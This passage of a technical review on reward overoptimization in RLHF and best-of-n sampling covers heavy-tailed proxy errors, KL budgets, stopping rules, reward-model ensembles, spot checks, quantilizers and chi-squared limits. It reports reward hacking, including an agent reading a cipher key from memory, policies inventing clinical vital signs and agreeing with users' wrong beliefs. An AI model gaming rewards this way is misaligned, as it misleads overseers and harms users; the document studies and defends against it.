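Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the chatbot's texts both looked roughly Gaussian. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Their tail was heavier than a Gaussian's, and an outlier in the exponential plot might have indicated a heavy tail. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range, which would match a tail of 1/x⁵, but it fluctuated elsewhere. The researchers gave more weight to the chatbot's texts because nobody uses random tokens as a reference policy.

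The search raised Starling's score from an average of 0.33 to 2.24. Using the resulting text 1% of the time, which takes 13 nats of divergence as noted earlier, would gain only about 0.02 points. Selecting the chatbot's better responses would gain far more at the same divergence. A stronger search could still find something worse, since there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because both models are small and old. A more basic limitation is that the tests examine the proxy reward U, whereas the theory concerns the error X. Kwa and colleagues consider it unusual for U to be light-tailed when X and the true reward V are both heavy-tailed, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe how it could easily happen. Suppose some outputs are disastrous but get ordinary scores. If true reward is −1,000 and the score is 1, the error is 1,001. The error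 then has a heavy upper tail because true reward has a heavy lower tail. True reward can still collapse in this case, even though proxy reward can't grow without limit.

This seems more likely for agents that act in the world than for chatbots. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose preferences drift toward what they have already seen. The proxy underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the correlation between proxy and goal was 0.8, but the version with the highest proxy score achieved 986 on the true goal, while the best version achieved 56,539. The errors appeared to be heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that feedback between an algorithm and its users may often make errors heavy-tailed, though they acknowledge that one simple simulation is weak evidence for this.

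### Errors among the highest-scoring outputs

More recent work mostly studies the true quality of the top-scoring outputs, which is closer to what a developer needs to know. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that overoptimization comes mainly from errors in the high-reward region, because exponential tilting gives those errors exponentially more weight. In its theoretical analysis, a reward model that ranks the best 40% of responses correctly allows a nearly optimal win rate, no matter how badly it ranks the rest.

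*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point for best-of-n. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so its result depends only on the average true reward at each rank. With n = 64, about half of the selected responses come from the top 1% by score. True reward can fall as n grows only if average true reward falls somewhere as the score rises, and the top 1% has little effect on the result until n approaches 100.

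They tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks whose answers a program can check, with 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the four highest-scoring responses were correct at least as often as the average response. The six exceptions were all on one task, writing short programs. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at best-of-2 and was 6 percentage points lower at best-of-32. With three others, any selection lowered accuracy. Even with Nemotron, which has 340 billion parameters, accuracy was 8 percentage points lower at best-of-32 than for a random response.

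A 7-billion-parameter Starling model, apparently the one with light-tailed scores in the 2024 tests, lost 17 points. The shape of the score distribution was uninformative more generally. Gui and colleagues tried to predict when limiting n would improve accuracy. The spread of the top scores predicted this worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.36, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The share of top-scoring responses that were correct had an AUC of 0.98. Ordinary ranking accuracy over all the responses was nearly as good at 0.97, so on this evidence a developer can learn a lot from conventional tests too. However, these AUCs are based on only nine positive cases out of 130.

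The way developers present responses to the reward model can also change which ones rank highest. With one reward model and a fixed set of answers to math problems, accuracy showed no clear decline up to best-of-256. When the reward model received the answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at best-of-4 and then fell by 6 points. Masking the question but keeping the usual chat format produced no clear decline, which suggests that the change in format caused at least part of the drop. Developers should therefore run such tests with the exact setup they will use in practice.

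Labeled answers also allow a better test for heavy tails. Incorrect answers all have the same true reward, so their scores differ only because of the error. Gui and colleagues recommend plotting, for each score level, the logarithm of the share of incorrect answers that score above it. The curve falls more and more steeply for a Gaussian error, approaches a straight line for an exponential one, and flattens out for a heavy-tailed one.

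A heavy tail in this plot may not matter in practice. In simulations with n up to 512, Gui and colleagues used errors from Student's t-distribution, whose tail falls like 1/x^ν. This tail is heavy for every ν, so true reward must eventually return to its starting level. True reward turned downward within the range tested for ν of 6 or less, but for ν = 30 it was still rising at n = 512. A finite sample also cannot show that true reward will never turn downward. A fault confined to the top one-millionth of scores would change the result of best-of-100 by at most 0.01% of the range of true reward, but reinforcement learning can make outputs with those scores common.

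### Harmful errors with light tails

As in the earlier length model, true reward can rise and then fall without any heavy tail. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose both groups have Gaussian scores. Correct answers have the higher mean, m_c against m_w, but incorrect answers have the larger standard deviation, s_w against s_c. For small n, the difference in means decides the contest, and more samples help. For large n, the difference in spread decides it, and accuracy falls toward zero. The top incorrect score catches up with the top correct one at roughly

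n = exp[(m_c − m_w)² / (2(s_w − s_c)²)]

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, this happens at about n = 7. If the standard deviations differ by 0.25 instead, it happens at about n = 3,000. A modest error in estimating the spread can therefore greatly change the estimated safe n.

Incorrect answers plausibly have a larger spread, since there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For graded quality, Gui and colleagues similarly prove that best-of-n eventually does worse than picking at random if Gaussian errors vary most among the worst outputs. In one simulation where this kind of error made true reward decline, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

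Average accuracy can hide such problems in other fields too. *CriticHack* (2026), which studies reward models that judge robots from images, reports a model whose low overall error hid failures in the cases that optimization made more common.

Pass/fail rewards show most clearly that a light tail doesn't guarantee safety. Code tests give a score of 0 or 1, so catastrophic Goodhart in the sense of Kwa and colleagues is impossible. Suppose that on a hard task, the reference policy solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts and passes the tests with a trick once in 1,000. Strong tilting produces a policy that passes every time, at a divergence of 6.9 nats, but 99% of its passes are tricks. If a real solution is worth 1, a failed attempt 0 and a trick −1, because someone will use the broken code, mean true reward falls from about −0.001 to −0.98.

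No quantity in this example exceeds 2. The harm comes from the ratio of tricks to real solutions among the outputs that pass, which no test of the scores' tail can measure. The terminal agent that read a cipher's key from memory instead of breaking the cipher was trained on rewards of this kind. To learn whether a pass/fail reward is safe to optimize, a developer has to inspect the outputs that pass, especially on tasks the reference policy rarely solves.

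## Setting the budget and deciding when to stop

A developer can base the initial KL budget on the amount of feedback used to train the proxy, since a reward model trained on few comparisons can identify few of the best answers.

### How much optimization the data can support

Aouad and colleagues prove that with M comparisons and a budget of K nats, the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

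where σ is the standard deviation of true reward. The σ√(2K) limit follows from the entropy inequality, as before. The limit that depends on M comes from a simplified model of feedback, which has a large pool of possible responses, each with an independent Gaussian true reward. Any given prompt makes a random share p of the pool relevant, and the policy has to choose among those. The comparisons give no information about responses outside the dataset. The share p therefore represents how well feedback generalizes. If p is large, a comparison collected for one prompt helps with many others.

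M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses. A response outside the data has an average expected reward, so choosing it gains nothing. Of the responses in the data, at most 2pM on average are relevant to the prompt. At best, the policy picks the best of these, or an average response if they are all poor. The highest of N independent Gaussian values is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. Setting N to 1 + 2pM limits the policy's expected gain over an average response to σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

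With p = 0.001, the limits are:

| Comparisons | Budget the data support (nats) | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1.9 | 2.0σ |
| 30,000 | 4.1 | 2.9σ |
| 300,000 | 6.4 | 3.6σ |
| 3,000,000 | 8.7 | 4.2σ |

Once the dataset is fairly large, collecting ten times as many comparisons adds only 2.3 nats. The divergence of best-of-n is roughly ln n − 1, so adding 2.3 nats means increasing n tenfold.

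The main difficulty is that nobody knows p for a real reward model. Aouad and colleagues treat it as a stylized quantity and don't estimate it. A tenfold error in p matters as much as a tenfold error in M, so with p = 0.0001, the 300,000 comparisons would support only 4.1 nats. The formula is therefore more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting one from scratch. If a developer has located the peak for one dataset, doubling the data justifies at most 0.7 nats more.

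The budget in the table is also an upper limit, and the corresponding gain may not be reachable. Aouad and colleagues show that gains of this order are achievable by comparing every pair among √(2M) responses, but their proof requires p√(2M) to be at least 4, which means at least 8 million comparisons when p = 0.001. The figures also suit best-of-n and tilting better than reinforcement learning, where much of the divergence comes from changes that don't affect the reward.

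### How well the formula fits

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with proxies of three sizes in the gold-model experiment described earlier. They enlarged the dataset by adding new prompts with 300 comparisons each, and found the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached with each proxy. If data are the limiting factor, this peak gain should grow in proportion to √(ln M).

Peak gain scaled very nearly as √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But ln M explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fit slightly better than √(ln M). For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(ln M) fit significantly better than ln M. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that the benefit of more data grows very slowly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

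These fits describe the height of the peak, but a developer setting a budget needs to know the KL at which it occurs. The researchers did not fit a formula for that.

The theory also doesn't explain why true reward falls after the peak. Its ideal proxy scores every response at its expected true reward given the comparisons, so a response outside the data gets an average score. For any policy, average proxy reward then equals average true reward. A larger budget can't make the best available policy worse, so true reward levels off instead of falling. Real reward models extrapolate, and they give very high scores to some responses unlike any in the data. Limited data can explain why gains stop, but the decline requires errors of this kind.

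A growing gap between the improvement the proxy predicts and the improvement people see is a warning sign that can appear before true reward starts to fall.

### Choosing n from a labeled sample

As with tilting, a developer using best-of-n can calculate the result for many values of n from one judged sample of the reference policy's answers. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose a procedure called HedgeTune. The developer collects answers with both a proxy score and a judgment of true quality, then replaces each proxy score with F, the share of reference answers that it beats. At the best n, the average of

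V × (1 + n ln F) × Fⁿ⁻¹

over the reference policy's answers is zero. The middle factor is positive only for answers in roughly the top 1/n by score. At n = 100, a further increase in n therefore shifts weight toward about the top 1% of answers and away from the rest. It helps only if the answers that gain weight are better on average than those that lose it.

The curve of average true reward against n can have more than one turning point, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one for any bounded true reward. A solution that is a peak is therefore not always the highest point. For example, suppose that true reward is 0 for the lower half of answers by proxy score, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 up to the 99.99th percentile, and 1 above that. Average true reward then climbs to 0.93 at n = 6, falls below 0.06 near n = 450, and passes 0.99 by n = 50,000. For best-of-n,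 the curve does have at most one turning point if average true reward at each proxy score changes direction at most once as the score rises. A developer can plot average quality by score to see whether this is plausible.

The procedure fails when the labeled sample contains too few high-scoring answers. Of 1,000 answers, only ten are in the top 1% and one is in the top 0.1%, so the sample provides almost no evidence about n = 1,000. The developer can detect this by repeating the calculation on random halves of the sample. If the recommended n changes a lot, the estimate depends on a handful of answers. This check won't reveal errors in the quality judgments, which is a concern when another language model makes them.

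Soft best-of-n can make a large n safer by selecting less aggressively. It draws n answers and chooses one with probability proportional to e^(λU), where U is the answer's proxy score, so a small λ favors the top scorer only slightly. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy wrong about only the top 5% of answers. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

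### Checking with a second reward model

In reinforcement learning, the developer has to monitor the policy as it changes. The check that takes the least effort is to score saved checkpoints with a second reward model that is not used to train the policy. If the training score rises while the second score stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting errors specific to the first model.

How much this check catches depends on how different the two models are. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five pretraining runs and five fine-tuning runs from each. Accuracy on ordinary test data varied little across the 25 models, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Their scores differed much more on answers that one of them had selected with best-of-n. Models from the same pretraining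 run as the selecting model scored its choices higher than models from other runs did, so they would be a poor check on it.

Training data can create the same problem. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences, and with PaLM 2, a general language model that was not trained on them. The PaLM 2 evaluation showed more overoptimization. A second reward model should therefore differ from the first in both its pretraining and its preference data. Even then, both models can make the same error, in which case both scores rise while quality falls.

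Scores also fluctuate, so a single drop is a poor reason to stop. *EvalStop* (2026) stops a run after several consecutive declines in a held-out evaluation and keeps the best earlier checkpoint. In simulations, it wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy runs, but those runs followed smooth formulas based partly on the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, and real runs may be less regular. Waiting for several declines means training past the peak, so the rule works only if the developer saves checkpoints often.

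Stopping when a good automatic detector finds reward hacking may work better than using a fixed KL penalty. The penalty acts much like early stopping, but the developer sets its strength in advance, whereas a detector can respond to what happens during training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used such a detector to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The resulting model did better in GPT-4's evaluation than one trained with the same kind of reward model and a KL penalty.

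A stopping point from one run may not suit the next. *SimHack* (2026) reports 325 training runs on programming exercises, using 33 training recipes. When reward hacking began depended on the recipe, chance, and how often the model hacked at the start. Sampling more answers per prompt made hacking begin earlier, and ordering the exercises from easy to hard made it worse. A developer who changes the recipe therefore can't rely on the old step count, and even runs with an unchanged recipe need monitoring.

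### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. Their disagreement can serve as a warning, and it can also lower the reward during training. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They tested three ways to combine the scores:

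- the mean of the five scores
- the lowest score
- the mean minus a constant times the variance of the scores

The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and, in some tests, reversed 25% of the labels. With best-of-n up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, neither using the ensemble's lowest score nor penalizing variance across its scores led to any overoptimization. Using the mean score did when the labels were noisy. In PPO training without a KL penalty, the lowest-score and variance-penalty methods reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 removed the rest without noticeably hurting performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger to prevent overoptimization, which clearly reduced the gold reward.

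Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show how the three rules are related. They replace the ensemble's scores R with

−β ln(average of e^(−R/β))

The formula approaches the mean score as β grows and the lowest score as β approaches zero. If the scores are Gaussian, it equals the mean minus variance/(2β). The choice of rule therefore determines how much weight to give the models that give the lowest scores.

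The variance rule can be too cautious when the scores are far from Gaussian. If eight of ten models score an answer 1 and two score it −1, then with β = 0.1 the full formula gives −0.84, but the variance rule gives −2.6, which is lower than any model's score. Variance estimates from small ensembles are also unreliable. With five models, the typical error is about 71% of the variance. For monitoring, averaging disagreement over many answers makes more sense than reacting to the disagreement on one.

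Both uses of an ensemble depend on its members making different errors. In the length example, all five models could learn the same one-point bonus from the same raters. The mean and the lowest score would then both include the full bonus, and the variance would be zero.

Eisenstein and colleagues found this kind of failure using real human preferences. Ensembles helped, especially when their members came from different pretraining runs. Summaries chosen by best-of-n with such an ensemble beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. But policies trained with reinforcement learning still exploited errors that the members shared. About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data contained lists, compared with roughly 50% of the policy's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied about twice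 as much from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

The preference data explain little of this drift. Preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and lists were equally common in preferred and rejected answers. Far from the training data, all the reward models in the ensemble can extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and their scores differ little when they do.

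Developers can look for such shared errors by logging the length, formatting, copying and repeated opening phrases of outputs at each checkpoint, and comparing them with the range in the preference data. A large shift means that the reward models are scoring answers unlike those in their training data, though it doesn't prove that quality has fallen. Falling agreement within the ensemble is also a warning. Eisenstein and colleagues saw agreement fall during reinforcement learning, especially with weak KL penalties. High agreement is poor evidence of safety, however, because the reward models can share the same errors.

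Later work supports this caution. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that evaluators built from different seeds or models can still make the same errors on the answers that optimization reaches. It also describes a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which choosing answers to label by ensemble disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. Disagreement was only weakly related to the models' errors.

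Ensembles that use less compute may make shared errors more likely. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a single network with three output layers reached about the same gold reward as three separate models. But the proxy and gold models both belonged to the OPT family, so the test could have missed errors common to that family. Sharing most of a network also removes the differences in pretraining that helped most in the experiments with human preferences.

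### Human spot checks

People can catch errors that every reward model shares, but only if they see the outputs that contain them. Random samples often miss rare errors, so the choice of outputs to check matters a great deal. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer trivia questions after a user stated a wrong belief. The model initially agreed with the wrong answer only 3.1% of the time, but the judge that supplied the proxy reward gave agreement higher scores. Strong tilting toward those scores raised the error rate to 37.7%.

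The researchers then labeled some answers, corrected the judge's scores for those answers and repeated the tilt. With 256 labels on answers drawn from the original model, the error rate stayed above 33%, because about 97% of the labeled answers were correct and did not reveal the judge's mistake. The error rate fell to 2.1% when the same number of labels went to answers drawn from what the researchers call the envelope distribution. The envelope starts from the policy that optimization against the current judge would produce, then gives extra weight to its less likely outputs. About half of the answers drawn this way were wrong. Finding all 116 possible answers took 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the original model.

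They found a similar effect when a model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete documentation, including vital signs, so training encouraged the model to invent them. The researchers used eight labeled notes to rewrite the judge's instructions. The share of notes with at least three invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training when the labeled notes came from the original model, but fell to 1.0% when they came from the envelope. A language model stood in for physician reviewers in this experiment, so it's unclear how well real ones would do.

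A developer can apply the same idea without calculating an exact envelope by doing a short trial run against the proxy, which produces the kinds of answers that further optimization would favor. Reviewers can check a sample of those answers, including some unusual ones, before the main run.

Spot checks fail when outputs look better than they are. Gao and colleagues note that people may choose outputs that only appear to match what they want, and cite a robot hand that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. More checks of the same kind won't fix this, but the developer can give part of the sample to experts with more time and better access to the facts. If the experts disagree with the ordinary reviewers more often as training continues, the policy is probably learning to satisfy the reviewers without doing the job better.

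### Fresh labels between rounds

The developer can also use new labels to repair the proxy, by training a new reward model on comparisons of the latest policy's answers before optimizing further. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds adds βd ln k to the gold reward. By that formula, going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, while going from three to four adds only 0.29βd.

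*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared answers to 1,000 instructions. Overoptimization tended to decrease from round to round, but most methods improved little after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far gave the best results. By Aouad and colleagues' formula, four times as much data supports at most 1.4 additional nats, so the diminishing returns are unsurprising.

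The experiment casts doubt on the assumption that distances add up across rounds. That assumption makes sense if each round continues from the previous policy, but this was the riskiest arrangement in the experiment. The policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. When the researchers chose the data in the same way but restarted from the original policy each time, results improved every round. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from a better reward model, and that a developer can get that benefit without carrying forward a damaged policy.

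Averaging the scores of reward models from different rounds worked less well than pooling the data from those rounds. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging did no better than using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, it came close to the results from pooled data by the fourth round.

Each round still needs a stopping point. Even when average proxy and gold scores were close, the difference between their full distributions grew again at high KL. Fresh labels also can't remove a bias the raters still have, such as a preference for long answers. If a new reward model scores the current policy below the original policy, the last round went too far, and restarting from the original policy is safer.

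## Choosing a restraint other than KL divergence

A policy can make a rare output common with only a small increase in KL divergence, and no stopping rule changes that. A developer who worries about rare harms can use a stricter measure of distance from the reference policy, or limit the reward or the situations an agent gets into. Stricter measures also limit rare successes, so the choice depends partly on whether the developer wants better versions of what the reference policy already does or something it almost never does.

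### One disaster under three limits

The main measures all depend on the density ratio, w = π(y)/π₀(y), which is how many times as likely an output is under the new policy as under the reference. KL divergence is the average of ln w under the new policy. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is the average of w under the new policy, minus one. An output that becomes 10,000 times as likely enters the KL average as 9.2 and the χ² average as 10,000. A third option is to cap the largest w.

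All three belong to one family, the Rényi divergences. For an order α above 1,

D_α = [1/(α−1)] × ln Σ π(y)^α π₀(y)^(1−α)

Zhang and colleagues explain that Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1. At order 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), and at infinite order it is the logarithm of the largest density ratio. It never decreases as the order increases. A policy with an order-2 divergence of at most 4.6 nats therefore also has a KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats, so every guarantee for a KL budget of that size still applies.

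Suppose the reference policy causes a disaster once in a million outputs, and divergence from it is limited to ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. If the limit is on KL divergence, the disaster's probability p can rise to 38%. If it is on Rényi divergence of order 2, p²/10⁻⁶ + (1−p)²/(1−10⁻⁶) can be at most 100, so p can rise to about 1%. A density-ratio cap of 100 allows 0.01%.

| Limit of 4.6 nats | One-in-a-million disaster | One-in-100,000 success | Largest gain in a Gaussian reward |
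|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 38% | 46% | 3.03σ |
| Rényi order 2 (χ² = 99) | 1% | 3.1% | 2.75σ |
| Density ratio of at most 100 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 2.67σ |

Intermediate orders give intermediate limits on the disaster's probability, about 4% at order 1.5 and 0.1% at order 4. The measures also differ in how much the limit falls when the disaster is rarer under the reference policy. If the reference policy caused it only once in a billion outputs, KL would still allow a probability of 25%, while order 2 would allow 0.03% and the cap 0.00001%.

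The last two columns show how much of the possible gain is lost under the stricter limits. If the quality of ordinary answers follows a Gaussian distribution, the loss is 9% with the χ² limit and 12% with the cap, which is small for such a large reduction in risk. The loss is far greater for a task that the reference policy solves once in 100,000 attempts, because the limits apply to rare successes in the same way as to rare disasters. A strict cap therefore suits a chatbot that needs polish, but it would block most of the learning in a reasoning model that has to master problems it almost never solves. The developer could allow larger gains by training in rounds and resetting the reference policy each time, but two rounds with a cap of 100 would also allow the disaster to become up to 10,000 times as likely.

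### Quantilizers

A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a version whose reference distribution might be the actions a human would take, weighted by likelihood. This quantilizer is a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

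The safety bound takes two lines to derive. The quantilizer gives each action in the top fraction a probability of π₀(a)/q and every other action zero, apart from a partial share for an action on the boundary. No action's probability therefore exceeds π₀(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm an action does, and is never negative, then

Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ Σ [π₀(a)/q] c(a) = (1/q) × (expected harm under the reference policy)

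A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% causes, in expectation, at most 100 times as much harm as the reference policy. The developer doesn't need to specify the harm in advance, and the bound holds even for heavy-tailed harms if their mean is finite.

No policy with the same guarantee gets more proxy reward than a quantilizer. If the bound must hold for every possible harm, it must hold for a harm that only one action causes, so no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as under the base policy. A quantilizer maximizes proxy reward under that cap by giving the highest-scoring action its full allowance, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. Best-of-n also obeys a cap, since drawing n times makes any output at most n times as likely to appear, but it gains a little less. Best-of-100 raises the mean of a Gaussian reward by 2.51σ, compared with 2.67σ for a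 quantilizer with q = 1%.

An old objection to agents that settle for "good enough" is that building a maximizer may be a good enough plan. MIRI replies that a quantilizer avoids this if the reference distribution gives such plans very low probability. If the reference policy would build a maximizer once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 1% does so at most once in 10,000.

To guarantee a useful result as well as limit harm, the developer needs to know something about the proxy's errors. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a version of Taylor's guarantee for true reward. The simplest version assumes that the proxy never underrates an action and that it overrates the reference policy's actions by at most k on average. The error can then be treated as a harm, so the quantilizer's average true reward is at least its average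 proxy reward minus k/q.

This gives a way to choose q. If the reference policy's proxy scores have a standard normal distribution, the best choices are:

| Average overrating, k | Best q | Guaranteed average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 2.6% | 1.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.33% | 2.7 |

Once k passes 0.4, no choice of q guarantees a result above zero. An online post, *Another view of quantilizers*, makes the similar assumption that the proxy is accurate on average under the reference distribution. If doing nothing is worth zero, the best worst-case strategy is to quantilize when the guaranteed result is positive and otherwise do nothing.

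The condition that the proxy never underrates an action is important because, without it, a quantilizer can do much worse than its reference policy. If a reference policy chooses equally often between an action with a hidden benefit of 1,000 points and one with a hidden harm of 1,000, the two cancel out on average and the policy looks safe. A quantilizer with q = 50% may choose only the harmful action, which doubles the expected harm from 500 to 1,000, the most the bound permits, and loses the offsetting benefit. Carey proves that when the hidden part of true reward has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the reference policy has any guarantee. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits don't, either imitation or plain maximization has a better guarantee than quantilizing.

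Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately bad proxies. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. The quantilizers learned by copying the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. They earned more true reward than a reinforcement learning agent trained on the proxy in all three tasks. They did substantially better than plain imitation of all the demonstrations only with the hopping robot at q = 1%, and somewhat worse on the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to one of those two, a pinball game. The networks only approximated true quantilizers, which may explain part of the shortfall. *When to use quantilization* similarly concludes from theory that quantilizing beats imitation when some fairly common actions are much better than average, and that imitation is better otherwise.

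A quantilizer is easy to implement when q is large. For q = 1%, a developer can draw 1,000 answers and pick one of the ten highest-scoring at random. At q = one in a million, sampling takes far more computation, and the system would need to search for high-scoring actions while preserving their relative probabilities. In a comment on a Forethought newsletter, one writer calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

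### χ² limits and the size of the error

A χ² limit makes it possible to bound the damage from a proxy's errors using only their standard deviation. The rise in mean error is the reference policy's average of (w − 1) times the error's deviation from its mean. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most the product of the two standard deviations, so

true gain ≥ proxy gain − s_X √χ²

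where s_X is the standard deviation of the error under the reference policy. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, prove that no smaller penalty would be valid if the standard deviation is all that is known.

If the one-in-a-million disaster does one point of harm, the standard deviation of the harm is 0.001. At χ² = 99, the expected loss is at most √99 times that, or about 0.01, which matches the 1% in the table. The KL bound depends instead on the sub-Gaussian parameter, which was at least 0.19 for the same disaster. A χ² limit also works for some heavy tails. The power-law error used earlier, with a tail of 1/x³, has a standard deviation of 0.87, so its mean can rise by at most 8.7 points at χ² = 99, while under a KL limit it can rise without bound. With a tail of 1/x^1.5, the variance is infinite and the mean can rise without bound under a χ² limit too. A density-ratio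 cap still works there because the average is finite.

The developer still has to estimate s_X, and ordinary samples can badly underestimate it, as they can σ.

If training charges for χ² instead of KL, the best policy is no longer an exponential tilt. With a penalty of (β/2)χ², it is

w = max(0, (U − t)/β)

where the threshold t makes the probabilities add up to one. Outputs below the threshold disappear, and above it the weight grows in a straight line with the score. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, compare the largest possible density ratios for rewards between 0 and R. Adding χ² to the penalty lowers the maximum from e^(R/β) to about 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.04, that is 26 instead of the 70 billion mentioned earlier. The same coefficient also allows less improvement under χ², so a developer who switches has to tune β again.

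Huang and colleagues turn this into a training method, χPO, by changing one line of DPO to replace ln w with w + ln w. The number of preference comparisons χPO needs to match a policy grows in proportion to that policy's average density ratio, C, which equals 1 + χ². A policy that always gives an answer the reference model gives 1% of the time has C = 100. For DPO, the number of comparisons can depend on the largest C among all the policies the network could represent, even when the good policy is close to the reference. They also describe a case in which every choice of β makes DPO either overoptimize or learn too little.

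The guarantee is more useful as an argument for χ² than for estimating how much data is needed. It contains a factor of e^(2R), which is about 22,000 when the reward range R is 5. Choosing the ideal β also requires knowing C for the policy one hopes to match.

Bakshi and Bose derive a stopping rule from the same bound. They study robot planners that sample possible plans and weight them by a learned score. If σ is the standard deviation of the error across the sampled plans, the guaranteed gain is largest when β√χ² equals σ. When σ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the scores, no weighting guarantees any gain, so the planner should not select at all. To estimate σ, they had 100 pairs of plans ranked. The rule was the safest of the fixes they tested. On two tasks it kept 86–94% of the starting policy's return, so it prevented a collapse but did worse than not searching. It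 also can't detect a bias that the learned score shares with whoever ranks the plans.

### Why best-of-n can fail with bounded rewards

Best-of-n caps the density ratio at n, but true reward can still fall as n grows, even when no score is extreme. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies this with true and proxy rewards that both lie in a fixed range. Let ε² be the proxy's mean squared error on the reference policy's answers. Since no answer becomes more than n times as likely, the mean squared error on the selected answers is at most nε², and the average error is at most ε√n. Drawing more samples raises the chance that one of them is good, but it also loosens this bound.

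Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and a proxy is perfect except on one answer in 10,000, which is worthless but gets the proxy's top score. Then ε is at most 0.01, so the proxy would look excellent on a test set. Best-of-100 picks a worthless answer 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 picks one 63% of the time.

Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case every method falls short of a good policy by an amount proportional to ε√C. Even with the ideal n, best-of-n can do worse, with a shortfall that shrinks only as ε^(2/3). Ignoring constants, an error of ε = 0.001 then gives a shortfall of 0.01 instead of 0.001. Best-of-n matches the best possible rate, up to a logarithmic factor, when the good policy has a small maximum density ratio as well as a small average one.

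The weakness is that n sets both how many answers the system examines and how far it relies on the proxy. The proposed alternative, inference-time pessimism, separates the two. The system draws n answers and uses them to estimate the threshold t in the χ² formula. It then goes through a fresh set of answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds t. With β = 0.05, no answer becomes more than about 21 times as likely as it was originally. In the example above, the worthless answers would make up at most about 0.2% of the output, however many samples the system drew.

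On grade-school math problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, with several base models. With inference-time pessimism, accuracy did not fall this way. But its guarantee is only a lower bound, so accuracy could still fall as n grows if it started above that bound. The developer still has to choose β.

### Rényi limits under heavy tails

Zhang and colleagues work out the best policy under a Rényi limit of any order. Unless the limit is loose enough to let the policy use only top-scoring outputs, the density ratio is proportional to

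max(0, U − t)^(1/(α−1))

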